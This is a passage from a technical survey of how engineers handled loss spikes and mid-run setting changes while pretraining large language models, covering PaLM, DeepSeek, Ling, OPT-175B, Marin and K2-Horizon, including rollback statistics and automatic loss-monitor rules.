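How far back the run goes may matter even more. The loss on a batch depends on the weights produced by earlier steps, so the model may have been deteriorating for a while before the software detects an extreme loss. If the output scores had been drifting for 50 steps, going back two would undo only a small part of the drift. Chen and colleagues did not test a rollback of 100 steps, so we can't tell from their experiment whether one would have worked. The experiment does show that a model can be so unstable that skipping individual batches hardly helps.

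The PaLM team didn't report a second run in which it left the spikes alone, so some of the 20 spikes might have passed without intervention, as they did in the runs that Pei and colleagues describe. Training finished with this method, but we don't know how many of the rollbacks were necessary.

Rollbacks have also fallen short at ordinary learning rates and very large scale. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training two mixture-of-experts models, with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion weights, at peak learning rates of 0.00027 and 0.0002. Simple rollbacks got training going again, but the spikes came back. The report doesn't mention skipping data in those rollbacks, so it doesn't directly test PaLM's method. The result fits Chen and colleagues' point that returning to an earlier state doesn't end the spikes if the model keeps drifting towards the next one.

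The DeepSeek team found that its spikes always coincided with extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers. In these layers, a router sends each token to a few of several hundred small networks, called experts, and the routing seemed to make the extreme values worse. The team's software therefore rolls training back a short way when it detects a spike and then, for a limited time, routes tokens using weights from some steps earlier. At step $t$, the model computes with weights $\theta_t$, but the router's choices come from $\theta_{t-\Delta t}$.

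This adds about 20% to the time per step, but only while it is switched on, so it adds negligible time to the whole run. The changed routing is meant to prevent another spike after the rollback has undone the damage from the first. The team also capped extreme values throughout training. It reports that the changed routing and the capping together kept training stable, but says it doesn't fully understand why they work.

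### Ling's automatic skip and retry

*Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes how Ant Group's Ling Team automated batch skipping without needing a checkpoint. The team developed the method for its mixture-of-experts models, the largest of which, Ling-Plus, has 290 billion weights and was trained on 9 trillion tokens.

The method works because the network computes the loss before the update rule changes any weights, so the software can detect a spike and discard the update. It then puts the data back at random into later batches. If the spike persists, it lowers the learning rate for the affected step. The team describes the retry slightly differently elsewhere in the report, writing that the software saves the data and repeats the training step.

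Skipping an update uses about one step of computation, compared with more than 100 for one of PaLM's rollbacks, and the model can still learn from the data when it is retried later. Each retry is also a small version of the replay test, because the model trains on the same text in a different state. If bad text alone caused the spikes, the retries would mostly fail. The Ling Team, like Chowdhery and colleagues, attributes spikes to specific combinations of data and the state of training, but it doesn't report how many retries succeeded and failed, which would test this.

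The evidence for a benefit is thin. The team shows the training loss before and after it introduced the method and calls the change an improvement, but doesn't quantify it. It describes the method as "relatively effective" compared with leaving spikes alone and says that benchmark scores rose consistently during training. The team saw no wide spikes or divergence with all its measures in place, but these also included a normalized output layer, a z-loss penalty on the router and a penalty for uneven use of the experts, so we can't tell how much the skipping contributed.

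The team mentions that faulty hardware also caused some spikes. A retry could get past such a spike simply because the hardware returned the right numbers the second time.

The method is limited because discarding one update doesn't undo the updates before it. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, even returning to the optimizer state from two steps earlier was not enough. When the weights are already in an unstable region, only the lower learning rate in Ling's method could help, because it makes the next update smaller.

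The Ling software skips updates automatically, so these skips don't count as human interventions. They are hardly separate from the update rule. Gradient clipping shortens a step when the gradient is too large, and engineers could write Ling's skip, which cancels a step when the loss is too high, into the same formula.

### What skipping changes in a run

An ordinary restart continues nearly the same path of training. A rollback with skipped batches starts a new one, with different data.

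Skipping batches removes little data. PaLM's training run skipped 200 to 500 batches at each of 20 spikes, for a total of 4,000 to 10,000 batches, or about 2% to 4% of its training steps. The Falcon runs skipped a billion tokens nine times, for a total of 9 billion. If the skipped text resembles the rest, skipping it does little more harm than shortening the run slightly. The batches around a spike may contain more repetitive text than usual, as the OLMo team found, but hundreds of batches will mostly contain ordinary text. Leaving out only the tokens with the highest losses is riskier because it may also remove hard examples that the model needs to learn from. This could explain why leaving them out slowed learning in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

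Going back to a checkpoint also uses little extra computing if the first attempt succeeds. If PaLM's engineers went back 100 steps each time and needed another 50 to notice the spike and stop the run, 20 rollbacks would lose 3,000 steps, or 1.2% of the run, plus the time for the restarts. Each failed attempt adds to the loss, and the loss is larger still if the engineers have to go back thousands of steps.

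The largest change is that someone now selects among possible paths. Suppose a run has to get through 20 dangerous stretches, and each attempt has a 1 in 4 chance of success. Without rollbacks, the chance of getting through all of them is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{20} \approx 10^{-12}.$$

With rollbacks, each stretch takes four attempts on average, or 80 in all, and the run almost certainly finishes. Nobody knows the real odds, many spikes pass without intervention, and attempts that start from the same checkpoint are not independent. But the example shows how a modest number of retries can make an otherwise nearly impossible training path routine, even though the update rule computed every step.

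Discarding branches also makes the published loss curve look smoother than the training was, because the curve leaves out the spikes on those branches. According to *K2-Horizon*, 69% of the spikes in the first phase of the largest model's pre-training happened on branches that the team later discarded, as did 35% of those in the second phase.

Engineers judge a branch almost entirely by its training loss and keep it if the loss returns to its earlier trend. They rarely know whether another branch would have produced a better model.

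## Changing the settings of a run in progress

Google's engineers got PaLM past its loss spikes by skipping data, without changing the run's settings. Meta's team mostly changed the settings of OPT-175B instead. Engineers also change runs that are going well, for example when a larger cluster becomes free or better data comes out.

### OPT-175B's learning rate, planned and actual

The linear decline planned for OPT-175B started from a peak of $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ after 2,000 warm-up steps. With about 2 million tokens in a batch, 300 billion tokens take roughly 143,000 steps, so the plan for any later step $t$ was

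$$\alpha_t = 1.2 \times 10^{-4} \left(1 - 0.9\,\frac{t - 2{,}000}{141{,}000}\right).$$

OPT's actual learning rate schedule depended on when the loss diverged. When it did, Zhang and colleagues lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint, and they report that the job then recovered. A table of training settings in Huawei's Ascend documentation lists cosine decay for GPT-3 and BLOOM, and "manual decay" for OPT.

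Susan Zhang, the first author of the OPT paper, described the restarts in two talks, one at a workshop in December 2022, which Teague summarised in *Has It Trained Yet?* (2022), and one at a Stanford seminar in March 2023, which Fu announced in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77* (2023). In the team's numbering, launch 12.42 was the 42nd relaunch of the twelfth run. From that launch on, the team routinely restarted with a lower learning rate. In units of $10^{-5}$, the setting went from 9.0 to 6.0, the value OpenAI had used for GPT-3, and then to 5.4 and 4.0. It went back up to 6.0, then down to 4.5, and reached 3.0 at launch 12.53. At least the first of these figures is the peak of a schedule, so the rate in use may have been lower. The planned schedule had no sudden drops and no increases after the warm-up.

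### Ten relaunches in November 2021

The team had five engineers, about 1,000 GPUs and three months, and it needed 33 days of uninterrupted training. It spent October on about ten trial runs, but a bug in the code that split the model between GPUs made some of them worthless. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a chapter of course notes, quotes a line from the logbook saying that idle machines cost $2,500 an hour. It also describes engineers who spent much of the day watching the curves and lowered the learning rate when the loss looked risky.

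Run 11, the first attempt at the full training, started on 5 November, according to *OPT-175B*, a web page of facts about the model. Its peak learning rate was five times GPT-3's, and the loss became unstable within a few hundred steps. The team then relaunched the run ten times.

| Launch | What the team changed |
|---|---|
| 11.1 | Learning rate from $3 \times 10^{-4}$ to $7.5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
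| 11.2 | Clipping threshold from 2.5 to 1.5 |
| 11.3 | Nothing (relaunch after a memory fault) |
| 11.4 | Less frequent evaluation, to save time |
| 11.5 | Clipping threshold from 1.5 to 1.0, because the gradient norm still spiked |
| 11.6 | Batches with a gradient norm above 1.0 skipped |
| 11.7 | New portion of data, weight decay from 0.05 to 0.1, $\beta_2$ from 0.98 to 0.95 |
| 11.8 | Weight decay back to 0.05, clipping off |
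| 11.9 | Settings of 11.7 with clipping on again, learning rate $6 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 11.10 | A matrix product rewritten, a different activation function |

Skipping batches at 11.6 helped little. After 11.10 the training continued, but the team couldn't tell whether the model was learning anything. In mid-November it abandoned run 11 and started run 12, with settings as close as possible to those published for GPT-3 and for Megatron, NVIDIA's library for training large models. To match them, the team removed some normalization layers, chose new starting values for the weights and raised the peak learning rate to $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$, all at once. Run 12 became the final model.

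According to Teague, the team had no formal process for systematic experiments and settled most questions by debate. With a deadline and an expensive cluster, that was probably the quickest way to get a working model. It also means that no one can tell from the record of run 11 which of the old settings was at fault. Each of the last four launches changed at least two things at once, and run 12 replaced most of the remaining old settings.

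### Loss scaling and the choice of a restart point

Many of these problems involved the number format. The OPT team kept the weights in FP16, a 16-bit format whose largest value is 65,504. The blog post *Lessons from OPT logbook* notes that FP16 exponents run only from −14 to 15. Numbers much below 0.00006 therefore lose precision, and those below about $3 \times 10^{-8}$, including many gradients, become zero.

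Loss scaling moves them into the range that the format can hold. The software multiplies the loss $L$ by a number $S$ before the backward computation, which makes every gradient $S$ times as large. It then divides by $S$ before clipping and before Adam uses the result:

$$g = \frac{1}{S}\,\frac{\partial (S L)}{\partial \theta}.$$

For example, a gradient of $2 \times 10^{-8}$ would round to zero in FP16. With $S = 1{,}024$ it becomes about $2 \times 10^{-5}$, which the format can store with an error of less than 0.2%.

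If $S$ is too large, some gradients exceed 65,504 and become infinite. A dynamic loss scaler therefore adjusts $S$ during training. When a gradient overflows, the scaler skips that step and lowers $S$, typically by half. After many consecutive steps without an overflow, it raises $S$ again.

Operators can therefore use $S$ to monitor a run. If $S$ starts at 1,024, eleven halvings bring it below 1. An overflow at $S = 1$ means that a number in the computation has exceeded 65,504 without being scaled up. When $S$ is below 1, the scaler shrinks gradients that were already too small. If the overflow happens in the forward computation, before the scaling, lowering $S$ can't prevent it, so every step overflows and $S$ falls towards zero.

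Zhang and colleagues noticed that when the loss diverged, the loss scale $S$ also tended to crash to zero and the norm of the final layer's activations (its outputs) tended to spike. They therefore looked for restart points at which $S$ was still at least 1.0 and after which the activation norm would fall instead of growing without limit.

Suppose the loss diverges at step 50,000, and $S$ is 0.25 for the checkpoint from step 49,000, 2 for the one from step 48,000 and 64 for the one from step 47,000. The checkpoint from step 49,000 is unusable. If the activation norm had begun to climb at step 47,800, a restart from step 48,000 would begin partway through the rise, so the engineers would choose step 47,000 and repeat another 1,000 steps. They still couldn't be sure that this checkpoint would work, because the norm after a restart also depends on the new learning rate.

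PaLM's engineers restarted training from a roughly fixed number of steps before the spike. The OPT team chose its restart points based on the model's internal state, which may begin to deteriorate well before the loss rises.

The team also tried resetting $S$ when it restarted the run. This helped the run recover from some divergences but not others. A reset can help if a brief overflow has left $S$ too low, but if the activations are still growing, $S$ soon falls again.

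BF16, the other common 16-bit format, has eight bits for the exponent instead of FP16's five. It covers nearly the same range as 32-bit numbers, so it usually needs no loss scaling, although it rounds more coarsely. According to Teague's minutes, the team failed to use it through an oversight. The rewritten product at launch 11.10 was a way around the same limit of FP16. Two matrices $A$ and $B$ and a scaling factor $n$ satisfy

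$$n\,(A B) = (\sqrt{n}\,A)(\sqrt{n}\,B),$$

but the two sides can behave differently on a computer. With $n = 0.01$, multiplying 300 by 300 first gives 90,000, which overflows, whereas 30 times 30 is only 900. Some of the work on OPT-175B therefore made up for a choice of number format, and a run in BF16 might not have needed it.

### Tighter clipping and a detour through SGD

Early in run 12, at launch 12.16, the team cut the clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.3, and Zhang and colleagues write that this helped with stability. Because Adam cancels any constant factor in the gradients, the lower threshold could help only by shrinking extreme gradients more than ordinary ones. As a fallback, the team could reset Adam's averages and warm up the learning rate again.

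The instability came back, and at launch 12.35 the team tried to replace Adam. The candidate was plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight by the learning rate times its gradient and keeps no averages. The engineers didn't install a new optimizer at first. They tried to make Adam imitate SGD by setting its constant $\epsilon$ to 100, far larger than $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, so that

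$$\alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon} \approx \frac{\alpha}{100}\,\hat m_t .$$

Raising $\alpha$ a hundredfold cancels the division. Setting $\beta_1$ to zero would then make $\hat m_t$ equal to the current gradient, reducing the update to plain SGD. After six launches, the team found that $\beta_1$ had never been zero and discarded the results.

Launch 12.41 used real SGD. It didn't improve matters, and the loss soon stopped falling. A bug had switched off weight decay, and the team later thought that the learning rate had probably been too low. A rough calculation supports this. A gradient clipped to a length of 0.3 and spread over 175 billion weights has a typical size per weight of at most

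$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{1.75 \times 10^{11}}} \approx 7 \times 10^{-7}.$$

Adam's largest steps are about the size of the learning rate $\alpha$, however small the gradients are, so a typical SGD step at the same learning rate would be more than a million times smaller. The stall is therefore weak evidence of whether SGD could have trained the model at a suitable rate. At 12.42 the team went back to AdamW and began lowering the learning rate.

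During the run, the engineers also switched to a newer version of Megatron. This sped up training and kept the activation norms lower, though the OPT paper doesn't explain why it affected the norms.

### Marin's 8B run

Marin is a project that trains language models in public. The team started training its first large model, with about 8 billion weights, without a finished recipe, and intended to add data and techniques as they became available. In its retrospective, the team divides the run into five phases, none of which it had planned.

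| Phase | Trillions of tokens | Main changes | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestrel | 0–2.7 | Starting settings | |
| Ocelot | 2.7–3.78 | Batch from 4 to 12 million tokens, learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0017 | Access to a different cluster |
| Jellyfish | 3.78–4.78 | Learning rate down to 0.00017, 30% specialised high-quality data | Main data set running out |
| Phoenix | 4.78–11.1 | Learning rate back to 0.0017, new main data set | More time available |
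| Starling | 11.1–12.75 | Learning rate down to 0.000017, new data, batch of 16 million tokens, z-loss | Time running out |

The first increase in batch size was threefold, from 1,024 to 3,072 sequences, although the overview in the retrospective gives it as 50%. The team multiplied the learning rate by $\sqrt{3}$ to match.

At about the same time, the team replaced its learning-rate schedule and corrected the model's settings for encoding token positions, having mistakenly used those of Llama 2 instead of Llama 3. The loss then spiked briefly. Marin attributes the spike to the new position settings but didn't investigate, and the larger batch or the higher learning rate could also have caused it.

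Raising the learning rate tenfold for Phoenix seemed more dangerous. The team raised it gradually over 2,000 steps while blending the old data with the new. They expected a large spike, but the loss only jumped and then settled slightly below where it had been before the first cooldown (a period when the learning rate falls). It may have settled lower because the new data was easier to predict.

In the first phase, the learning rate strongly affected the loss in the short term. The schedule initially lowered the rate for 1,000 steps in every 10,000 and then raised it again. The team later doubled the length of the cycles, and both the training loss and the loss on similar text dropped noticeably in each period of low rates. Part of such a drop is temporary, because smaller steps let the weights settle and larger steps disturb them again. Zhang and colleagues report that their learning-rate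 changes during the OPT-175B run had clear effects on validation perplexity, a measure of the loss on text outside the training data. Because some of the improvement after a cut may be temporary in the same way, it doesn't show that the cut improved the final model.

The team added z-loss, the penalty on large output scores, after a more careful investigation. While the main run continued, the team took a copy of the model from the end of the first cooldown and lowered the learning rate further. The training loss began to rise slowly, and neither resetting the optimizer state nor removing weight decay stopped it. The loss also rose in another branch with a slightly higher final learning rate and some new data. The team then tracked the size of the weights layer by layer and found that those in the output layer were growing without limit. Adding z-loss fixed the problem. The team tested all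 this on side branches, so the main run wasn't set back, and its last cooldown included z-loss from the start.

### Marin's 32B run

The team reused most of this recipe for a model with 32 billion weights. The first changes were again due to hardware. The run began on four groups of Google's TPU processors, which Google could take back at short notice. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes recovery from these interruptions as nearly automatic. When spare capacity shrank at step 18,500, the team continued on three groups and cut the batch from 8,192 sequences to 7,680, because 8,192 isn't divisible by three. At step 21,010, it moved to a reserved cluster of older processors and restored the batch size.

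The loss had many more spikes than in the 8B run, but it recovered quickly each time. Outsiders who saw the public curves disagreed about them, and some told the team that the run was doomed. According to Marin's retrospective on the 32B model, the team tried several remedies while the run continued:

- At about step 56,400 it lowered the clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.2, because the gradient norm was usually around 0.2 and often rose well above that before a spike. The spikes continued.
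- At about step 72,200 it began to limit the size of Adam's updates, since unusually large updates came before the jumps in both the gradient norm and the loss. The software shortened any update more than two standard deviations above the average of the last 128 steps. This may have made the spikes milder.
- It also had the software skip such updates entirely, which didn't end the spikes either.

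If the noise were normally distributed, the two-standard-deviation limit would affect about one ordinary step in 44, so these remedies also interfered with normal training. The team accidentally turned off the limit on updates from about step 74,000 to step 80,000, and thinks this may have worsened what came next.

Near step 80,000, the loss spiked. The spike was small in absolute terms, but the loss stayed higher than before and more spikes followed. The team tried several ways to save the run, each starting from the checkpoint at step 80,000.

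| Branch | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt optimizer state | History of update sizes restored from the last good checkpoint | Steadier for a few thousand steps, then more spikes |
| Muon | Different optimizer, learning rate of 0.002 | Lower loss at first, then a lasting rise |
| QK-norm | Queries and keys rescaled in every attention block, learning rate warmed up again | No more spikes |

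The team had known about QK-norm from the beginning but left it out because the 8B run and a trial with 70 billion weights had been stable without it. It then added QK-norm to a model that had already trained on 2.7 trillion tokens, keeping the other weights and Adam's averages. The loss jumped at first because the attention blocks had been trained without the rescaling. It recovered within about 10 billion tokens according to the retrospective, or 6.5 billion according to Marin's earlier report on the spikes.

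At 33.6 million tokens per step, that is only 200 to 300 steps, well inside the 1,000-step warm-up of the learning rate. The low rate probably made the recovery look faster than it was, and the earlier report mentions that the loss overshot during the warm-up before settling slightly below its old course. More impressively, the model trained for another 80,000 steps on the new architecture without the spikes.

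A second rollback came near the end. The final cooldown ran from step 160,000 to step 192,000, and the finished model did unexpectedly badly on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The cause was an old copy of a data set, which included the test questions in a different format from the one the evaluation used. Training on them had led the model to assign a low probability to the usual format, which lowered its score, although training on test questions normally raises scores.

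The training loss had also shifted abruptly near step 190,000, although the loss on separate evaluation text was unaffected. This pointed to the order of the data. The data loader picked the text for position $x$ using the formula

$$p(x) = (a x + b) \bmod N,$$

where $N$ is the number of blocks of text and $a$ and $b$ are fixed whole numbers. The formula uses every block exactly once if $a$ and $N$ have no common factor, but it doesn't always mix them well. With a million blocks and $a = 7$, for example, 1,000 consecutive picks all come from a stretch that makes up 0.7% of the data. If the blocks are stored by subject or source, the batches then drift through the data set and the loss drifts with them.

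The team restarted from step 160,000 with a better shuffling method and different mathematical data, then added Python code at about step 174,000. The discarded cooldown had used 1.07 trillion tokens, a sixth of the 6.4 trillion the final model was trained on. The new version scored 69.1% on GSM8K, up from 54.7%, and 42.7% on HumanEval, a programming test, up from 29.3%. Its average over 19 tests rose from 63.0% to 65.2%.

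### Corrections and opportunities

Some mid-run changes are attempts to correct a run that is going wrong. These include OPT-175B's lower learning rates, the tighter clipping in both projects and the switch to QK-norm. Other changes are opportunistic and respond to something outside the run, such as Marin's moves between clusters and its new data sets. The newer version of Megatron served both purposes. Correcting the position settings in the 8B run fits neither category well, because the mistake had caused no visible trouble.

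The number of changes made to a run is a poor measure of how unstable it was. Marin's team changed the hardware, batch size, learning rate and data during its 8B run, but describes the first two phases as fairly stable, with very few spikes. The run might have finished without most of these changes if the team had kept the original hardware and had enough data. OPT-175B had diverged before many of its changes, and might not have finished without some intervention.

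Comparing the loss before and after a change can also mislead in different ways for the two kinds. Engineers make corrective changes when the loss is unusually high, and it often comes down again without intervention, so a change can appear to have caused a recovery that would have happened anyway. Opportunistic changes aren't prompted by a high loss, but engineers tend to make several at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. For example, a move to a new cluster can lead them to change the batch size, and then the learning rate to suit it.

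### Why a single run can't show which change worked

To measure the effect of a change, engineers would need to know what the loss would have been without it. Let $L_t(1)$ be the loss at step $t$ with the change, and $L_t(0)$ the loss at the same step without it. The log of a single run contains $L_t(1)$ and the loss $L_s(0)$ at some step $s$ before the change. The difference between these two is

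$$L_t(1) - L_s(0) = \big[L_t(1) - L_t(0)\big] + \big[L_t(0) - L_s(0)\big].$$

The loss after a mid-run change reflects both the effect of the change and what would have happened anyway. Separating the two requires a control, a second run that continues from the same checkpoint with its settings unchanged. They are hardest to separate when operators lower the learning rate only because the loss looks risky, as the OPT team did. If no divergence follows, the change may have prevented one, or none may have been coming.

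When engineers try one remedy after another until a run recovers, the last remedy will look like the one that worked, even if none of them had any effect. Suppose that every restart has a one in three chance of getting past a bad stretch, whatever the engineers change. The probability that the run recovers within five attempts is then $1 - (2/3)^5 \approx 87\%$.

Repeated recoveries strengthen the case for lowering the learning rate in OPT-175B. The talk lists five reductions from launch 12.42 on. If a plain restart had a one in three chance of recovering the run each time, five recoveries in a row would have a probability of 0.4%. But the list omits several launches in between, some of which may have failed. Each recovery also combined a lower learning rate with a carefully chosen checkpoint. The evidence suggests that the combination worked, but doesn't show how much the learning rate contributed.

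Marin's evidence for QK-norm is better, because several branches started from the same weights. The branch with the rebuilt optimizer state kept the old architecture, so it is a rough control. Its loss spikes returned within a few thousand steps, while the branch with QK-norm had none for 80,000. The QK-norm branch also had a new warm-up, but this ended after 1,000 steps and is unlikely to explain the later stability. Each branch ran only once, and all of them started from a checkpoint that the missing limit on updates may have damaged. The comparison shows that QK-norm stabilized this model, but not that the model needed it from the start. Marin points out that Meta trained larger Llama 3 models without it.

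The two versions of the final cooldown also started from one checkpoint and had the same learning-rate schedule, but they are a weaker comparison because the team changed the shuffling and the data together. We therefore can't tell how much of the gain came from each change. The added Python code probably contributed to the improvement on HumanEval, while the new shuffling seems to have removed the sudden shift in the loss.

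Proper controls would have been expensive for OPT-175B. At top speed, 1,000 steps took nearly six hours, so a 3,000-step control would have occupied the whole cluster for about 17 hours and cost around $43,000 at the logbook's rate. The team would have had to pause the main run and pay this amount for every change it wanted to test.

Smaller models take less compute to test but may not have the same problem. According to Teague's minutes, many of OPT-175B's instabilities were hard to reproduce at smaller scales. Larger models aren't always less stable, though. The OPT team found its 66-billion-weight model even less stable than the 175-billion-weight one, and Marin's 70-billion-weight trial ran smoothly without QK-norm, which its 32-billion-weight model turned out to need.

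## Automatic monitors and the decisions left to engineers

OPT-175B's engineers watched the training curves themselves to spot trouble. The K2 Team gave most of this work to a program when training its largest K2-Horizon model. *K2-Horizon* describes the program's rules in enough detail to work out which spikes it could handle and which it had to leave to people.

### The loss monitor

The K2 Team runs its jobs through an in-house tool that can launch a run, stop it cleanly or relaunch it from the most recent valid checkpoint. After a hardware failure, the relaunch is automatic. A separate program, the loss monitor, checks whether training is going well. Every 30 minutes it reads the loss at each step of the last 35 minutes. Successive readings overlap by five minutes so that the monitor doesn't miss a spike at the boundary between them. It then applies two tests.

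| Test | Consecutive steps | Every loss above | Highest loss above | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 5 | 0.95 | 0.99 | Notify the engineers |
| Restart | 10 | 0.97 | 1.2 | Resume from a checkpoint |

Late in the first phase of pre-training, the normal loss was about 0.88. The single-step spike to 1.07 described earlier would have met neither condition, because the steps around it were normal. The spike that kept the loss above 2 for 151 steps would have met both. If the loss had settled at 1.1, the alert would have gone off, but no step would have exceeded 1.2, so an engineer would have had to decide what to do.

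Most of the spikes on the accepted trajectory were too small to meet the restart test. The median peak score in the first phase corresponds to a loss of only about 1.08, assuming the loss fluctuated as much as it did around the single-step spike.

When the restart test finds a bad stretch that begins at step $s$, the monitor relaunches the run from step

$$250 \left\lfloor \frac{s}{250} \right\rfloor ,$$

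the last multiple of 250 at or before $s$. For a stretch that begins at step 50,240, this is step 50,000. For one that begins at step 50,255, it is step 50,250, only five steps before the trouble. The distance depends on where the spike happens to fall between two checkpoints. The monitor also only reloads a checkpoint, without skipping data as PaLM's engineers did. If the model began to deteriorate 50 steps before the loss rose, a checkpoint from five steps before the rise already contains most of the damage.

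### A data change that outdated the thresholds

The monitor's thresholds are fixed loss values, so they suit only one stage of a run. An untrained model that gives equal probability to all 250,624 tokens in the vocabulary has a loss of $\ln 250{,}624 \approx 12.4$, so the team could have used thresholds near 1 only after most of the drop from that level.

The thresholds became outdated again halfway through pre-training. After 210,000 steps, or about 7 trillion tokens, the team switched to a data mixture with more web text and replaced some of the source code with examples of reasoning about code. This second phase ran for another 240,000 steps. The loss averaged 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps of the first phase and 1.10 over the first 100 steps of the second. It fell to 1.01 by step 50,000 of the second phase and to 0.98 at the end. The two phases used different text, so the higher loss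 doesn't mean the model had become worse.

The average loss would have been above the old threshold of 0.97 throughout the second phase, so long stretches of normal training would have met the first condition of the restart test. A single step above 1.2 would then have triggered a restart, which the ten-step window is meant to prevent. To keep the old margins above the normal loss, the team would have needed thresholds of about 1.10 and 1.33 at step 50,000, and about 1.07 and 1.30 by the end. *K2-Horizon* warns that the thresholds need retuning when the loss range shifts, but it lists only one set.

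A threshold tied to the recent median, like the spike score, would adjust automatically, but it would miss slow deterioration that a fixed threshold would eventually catch.

### Spikes and rollbacks in six runs

The table covers all six pre-training runs. A rollback here is any resumption that went back more than 250 steps. The rates are calculated from the counts.

| Model | Steps | Spikes on accepted trajectory | Spikes on erased branches | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps | Deepest rollback (steps) |
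|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 453 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 3.9 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 1.2 | 2,747 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 2,072 |
| 375B, first phase | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 13.8 | 4,217 |
| 375B, second phase | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 4.6 | 3,761 |

The largest model was rolled back 40 times, 35 of them after a spike. Each of the 40 rollbacks discarded more than 250 steps, and the largest in each of the two phases discarded 4,217 and 3,761. Together they discarded at least 17,500 steps, or nearly 4% of the length of the run. The true figure is probably higher, since it's unlikely that many of the other 38 discarded only just over 250 steps.

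Model size alone doesn't explain how many rollbacks a run needed. The 7B model had the most, while the 32B model, trained on the same batches, had fewer than a third as many. The number of spikes doesn't explain it either. The 3.7B model had 225 spikes on its accepted trajectory and needed one rollback, while the 32B model had 100 and needed 13.

The 7B model's longest rollback also went back five times as many steps as the 375B model's. It discarded about 440 billion tokens of training, compared with about 140 billion for the 375B model. The two rollbacks wasted roughly the same amount of computation, because the 375B model uses more than three times as many weights for each token.

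The largest model had far fewer rollbacks per step in the second phase than in the first. The new data or the reset of Adam's averages may have helped. The model was also further along in its training, and the team may have set the new thresholds less strictly. Everything changed at the same boundary, so the logs don't show how much each factor contributed.

Mid-training followed pre-training and used another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected data in four stages, with sequences of up to 512,000 tokens. Over these 57,000 steps, the 375B run restarted 30 times from its latest checkpoint and rolled back three times. *K2-Horizon* calls these interruptions far milder than those in pre-training. That is true of how far the run went back, which was never more than 1,249 steps, but rollbacks happened 5.3 times per 100,000 steps, slightly more often than in the second phase of pre-training.

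The spikes were also mostly smaller. The accepted trajectory had 12 spikes in mid-training, and only two, both in the first stage, scored above 10. The learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak during that stage and stayed there, which fits the suspicion that high learning rates promote spikes. The last two stages had no rollbacks, but they lasted only 9,500 steps. At the second phase's rollback rate, a stretch of that length would have none about 65% of the time.

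### More than forty resumes from one checkpoint

The monitor's limits showed during a stretch of about 1,000 steps near the end of the first phase. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500, and the loss spiked again, slightly earlier. Of ten resumes from this checkpoint, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps.

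After a rollback to step 196,000, the run finally passed the dangerous point without a spike. So did four later resumes from step 199,500, presumably using the new branch's own checkpoint. But new spikes appeared near steps 199,860 and 199,900, and then near 200,520. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times but got no further until a rollback to step 200,000.

The old branch spiked in five of six attempts, and the new one in none of five. If both had been equally likely to spike, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 1.3% of the time, although attempts that share a checkpoint aren't fully independent. The deeper rollback probably prevented the spikes.

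*K2-Horizon* doesn't mention skipping any data. If the batches stayed the same, they were not enough to cause the spike by themselves, which agrees with PaLM's replay test. Small numerical differences between attempts rarely changed the outcome over 40 steps, but over 3,500 steps they apparently grew large enough for the run to avoid the spike. A hardware fault that damaged the weights between steps 196,000 and 199,500 would produce the same pattern, since the fault would probably not recur on the second pass.

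The team had to go back about 3,500 steps in the first case but only about 500 in the second, so no single distance would have suited both. Storage also limited the choice, because the team deletes most old checkpoints after a while and usually keeps only one for every 5,000 steps.

The team knew that its monitor could resume endlessly from the same checkpoint and deliberately added no safeguard against this. When a run fails repeatedly at one step, an engineer suspects the checkpoint and decides how far to go back. An automatic rollback could discard thousands of steps when the real cause was, say, a faulty machine that needed replacing.

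Waiting for that decision can waste many hours. Forty attempts of about 20 steps each use little computation, but the monitor checks the loss only every 30 minutes, so it can trigger at most two resumes an hour. If it triggered all forty, the loop lasted about 20 hours. A simple rule might have ended it sooner, for example by going back 500 steps after three failures and doubling the distance after every three more. In the second case, the first such jump would have returned the run to step 200,000, from which it did recover. ByteRobust already tries progressively stronger remedies for crashes, but the K2 monitor has only one remedy for spikes.

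The loop also inflates the spike count. A spike that recurs in ten replays counts ten times, so this stretch may account for about 45 of the 184 spikes on erased branches in the first phase. Without them, the share of spikes on erased branches would fall from 69% to about 63%. But the loop has little effect on the rollback count. Each resume from step 200,500 went back only about 20 steps, so more than forty of them are left out of the 40 rollbacks in the table.

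### Who ordered the rollbacks

*K2-Horizon* classifies resumptions only by distance, so the rollbacks in its table can include ones the monitor made without an engineer. Suppose a wide spike begins at step 50,240 and the run has reached step 50,300 by the next check. The monitor resumes from step 50,000, which is 300 steps back and counts as a rollback. Even if an engineer decides to stop a run at step 50,300 and resume from step 50,250, that counts as a restart.

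The longest rollbacks must have been human decisions, unless the later checkpoints were unusable. The monitor covers only the last 35 minutes of training, so it could have gone back 4,217 steps only if the run had completed nearly 4,000 steps in that time. At that speed, all of pre-training would have taken less than three days, yet the much smaller post-training took 13. The length of a rollback of a few hundred steps doesn't show whether a person or the monitor triggered it.

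Some of the shallow resumes don't fit the monitor's rules either. In one attempt from step 199,500, the loss passed 9 at step 199,540 and the run stopped at step 199,543. The spikes in these replays began no earlier than step 199,538, too late for the restart test to have found ten high steps in a row. Unless the last few steps are missing from the log, a crash, a person or another program ended that attempt. The number of human interventions in the run therefore remains unknown, even though the team published the loss at every step.

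### What a loss monitor can't decide

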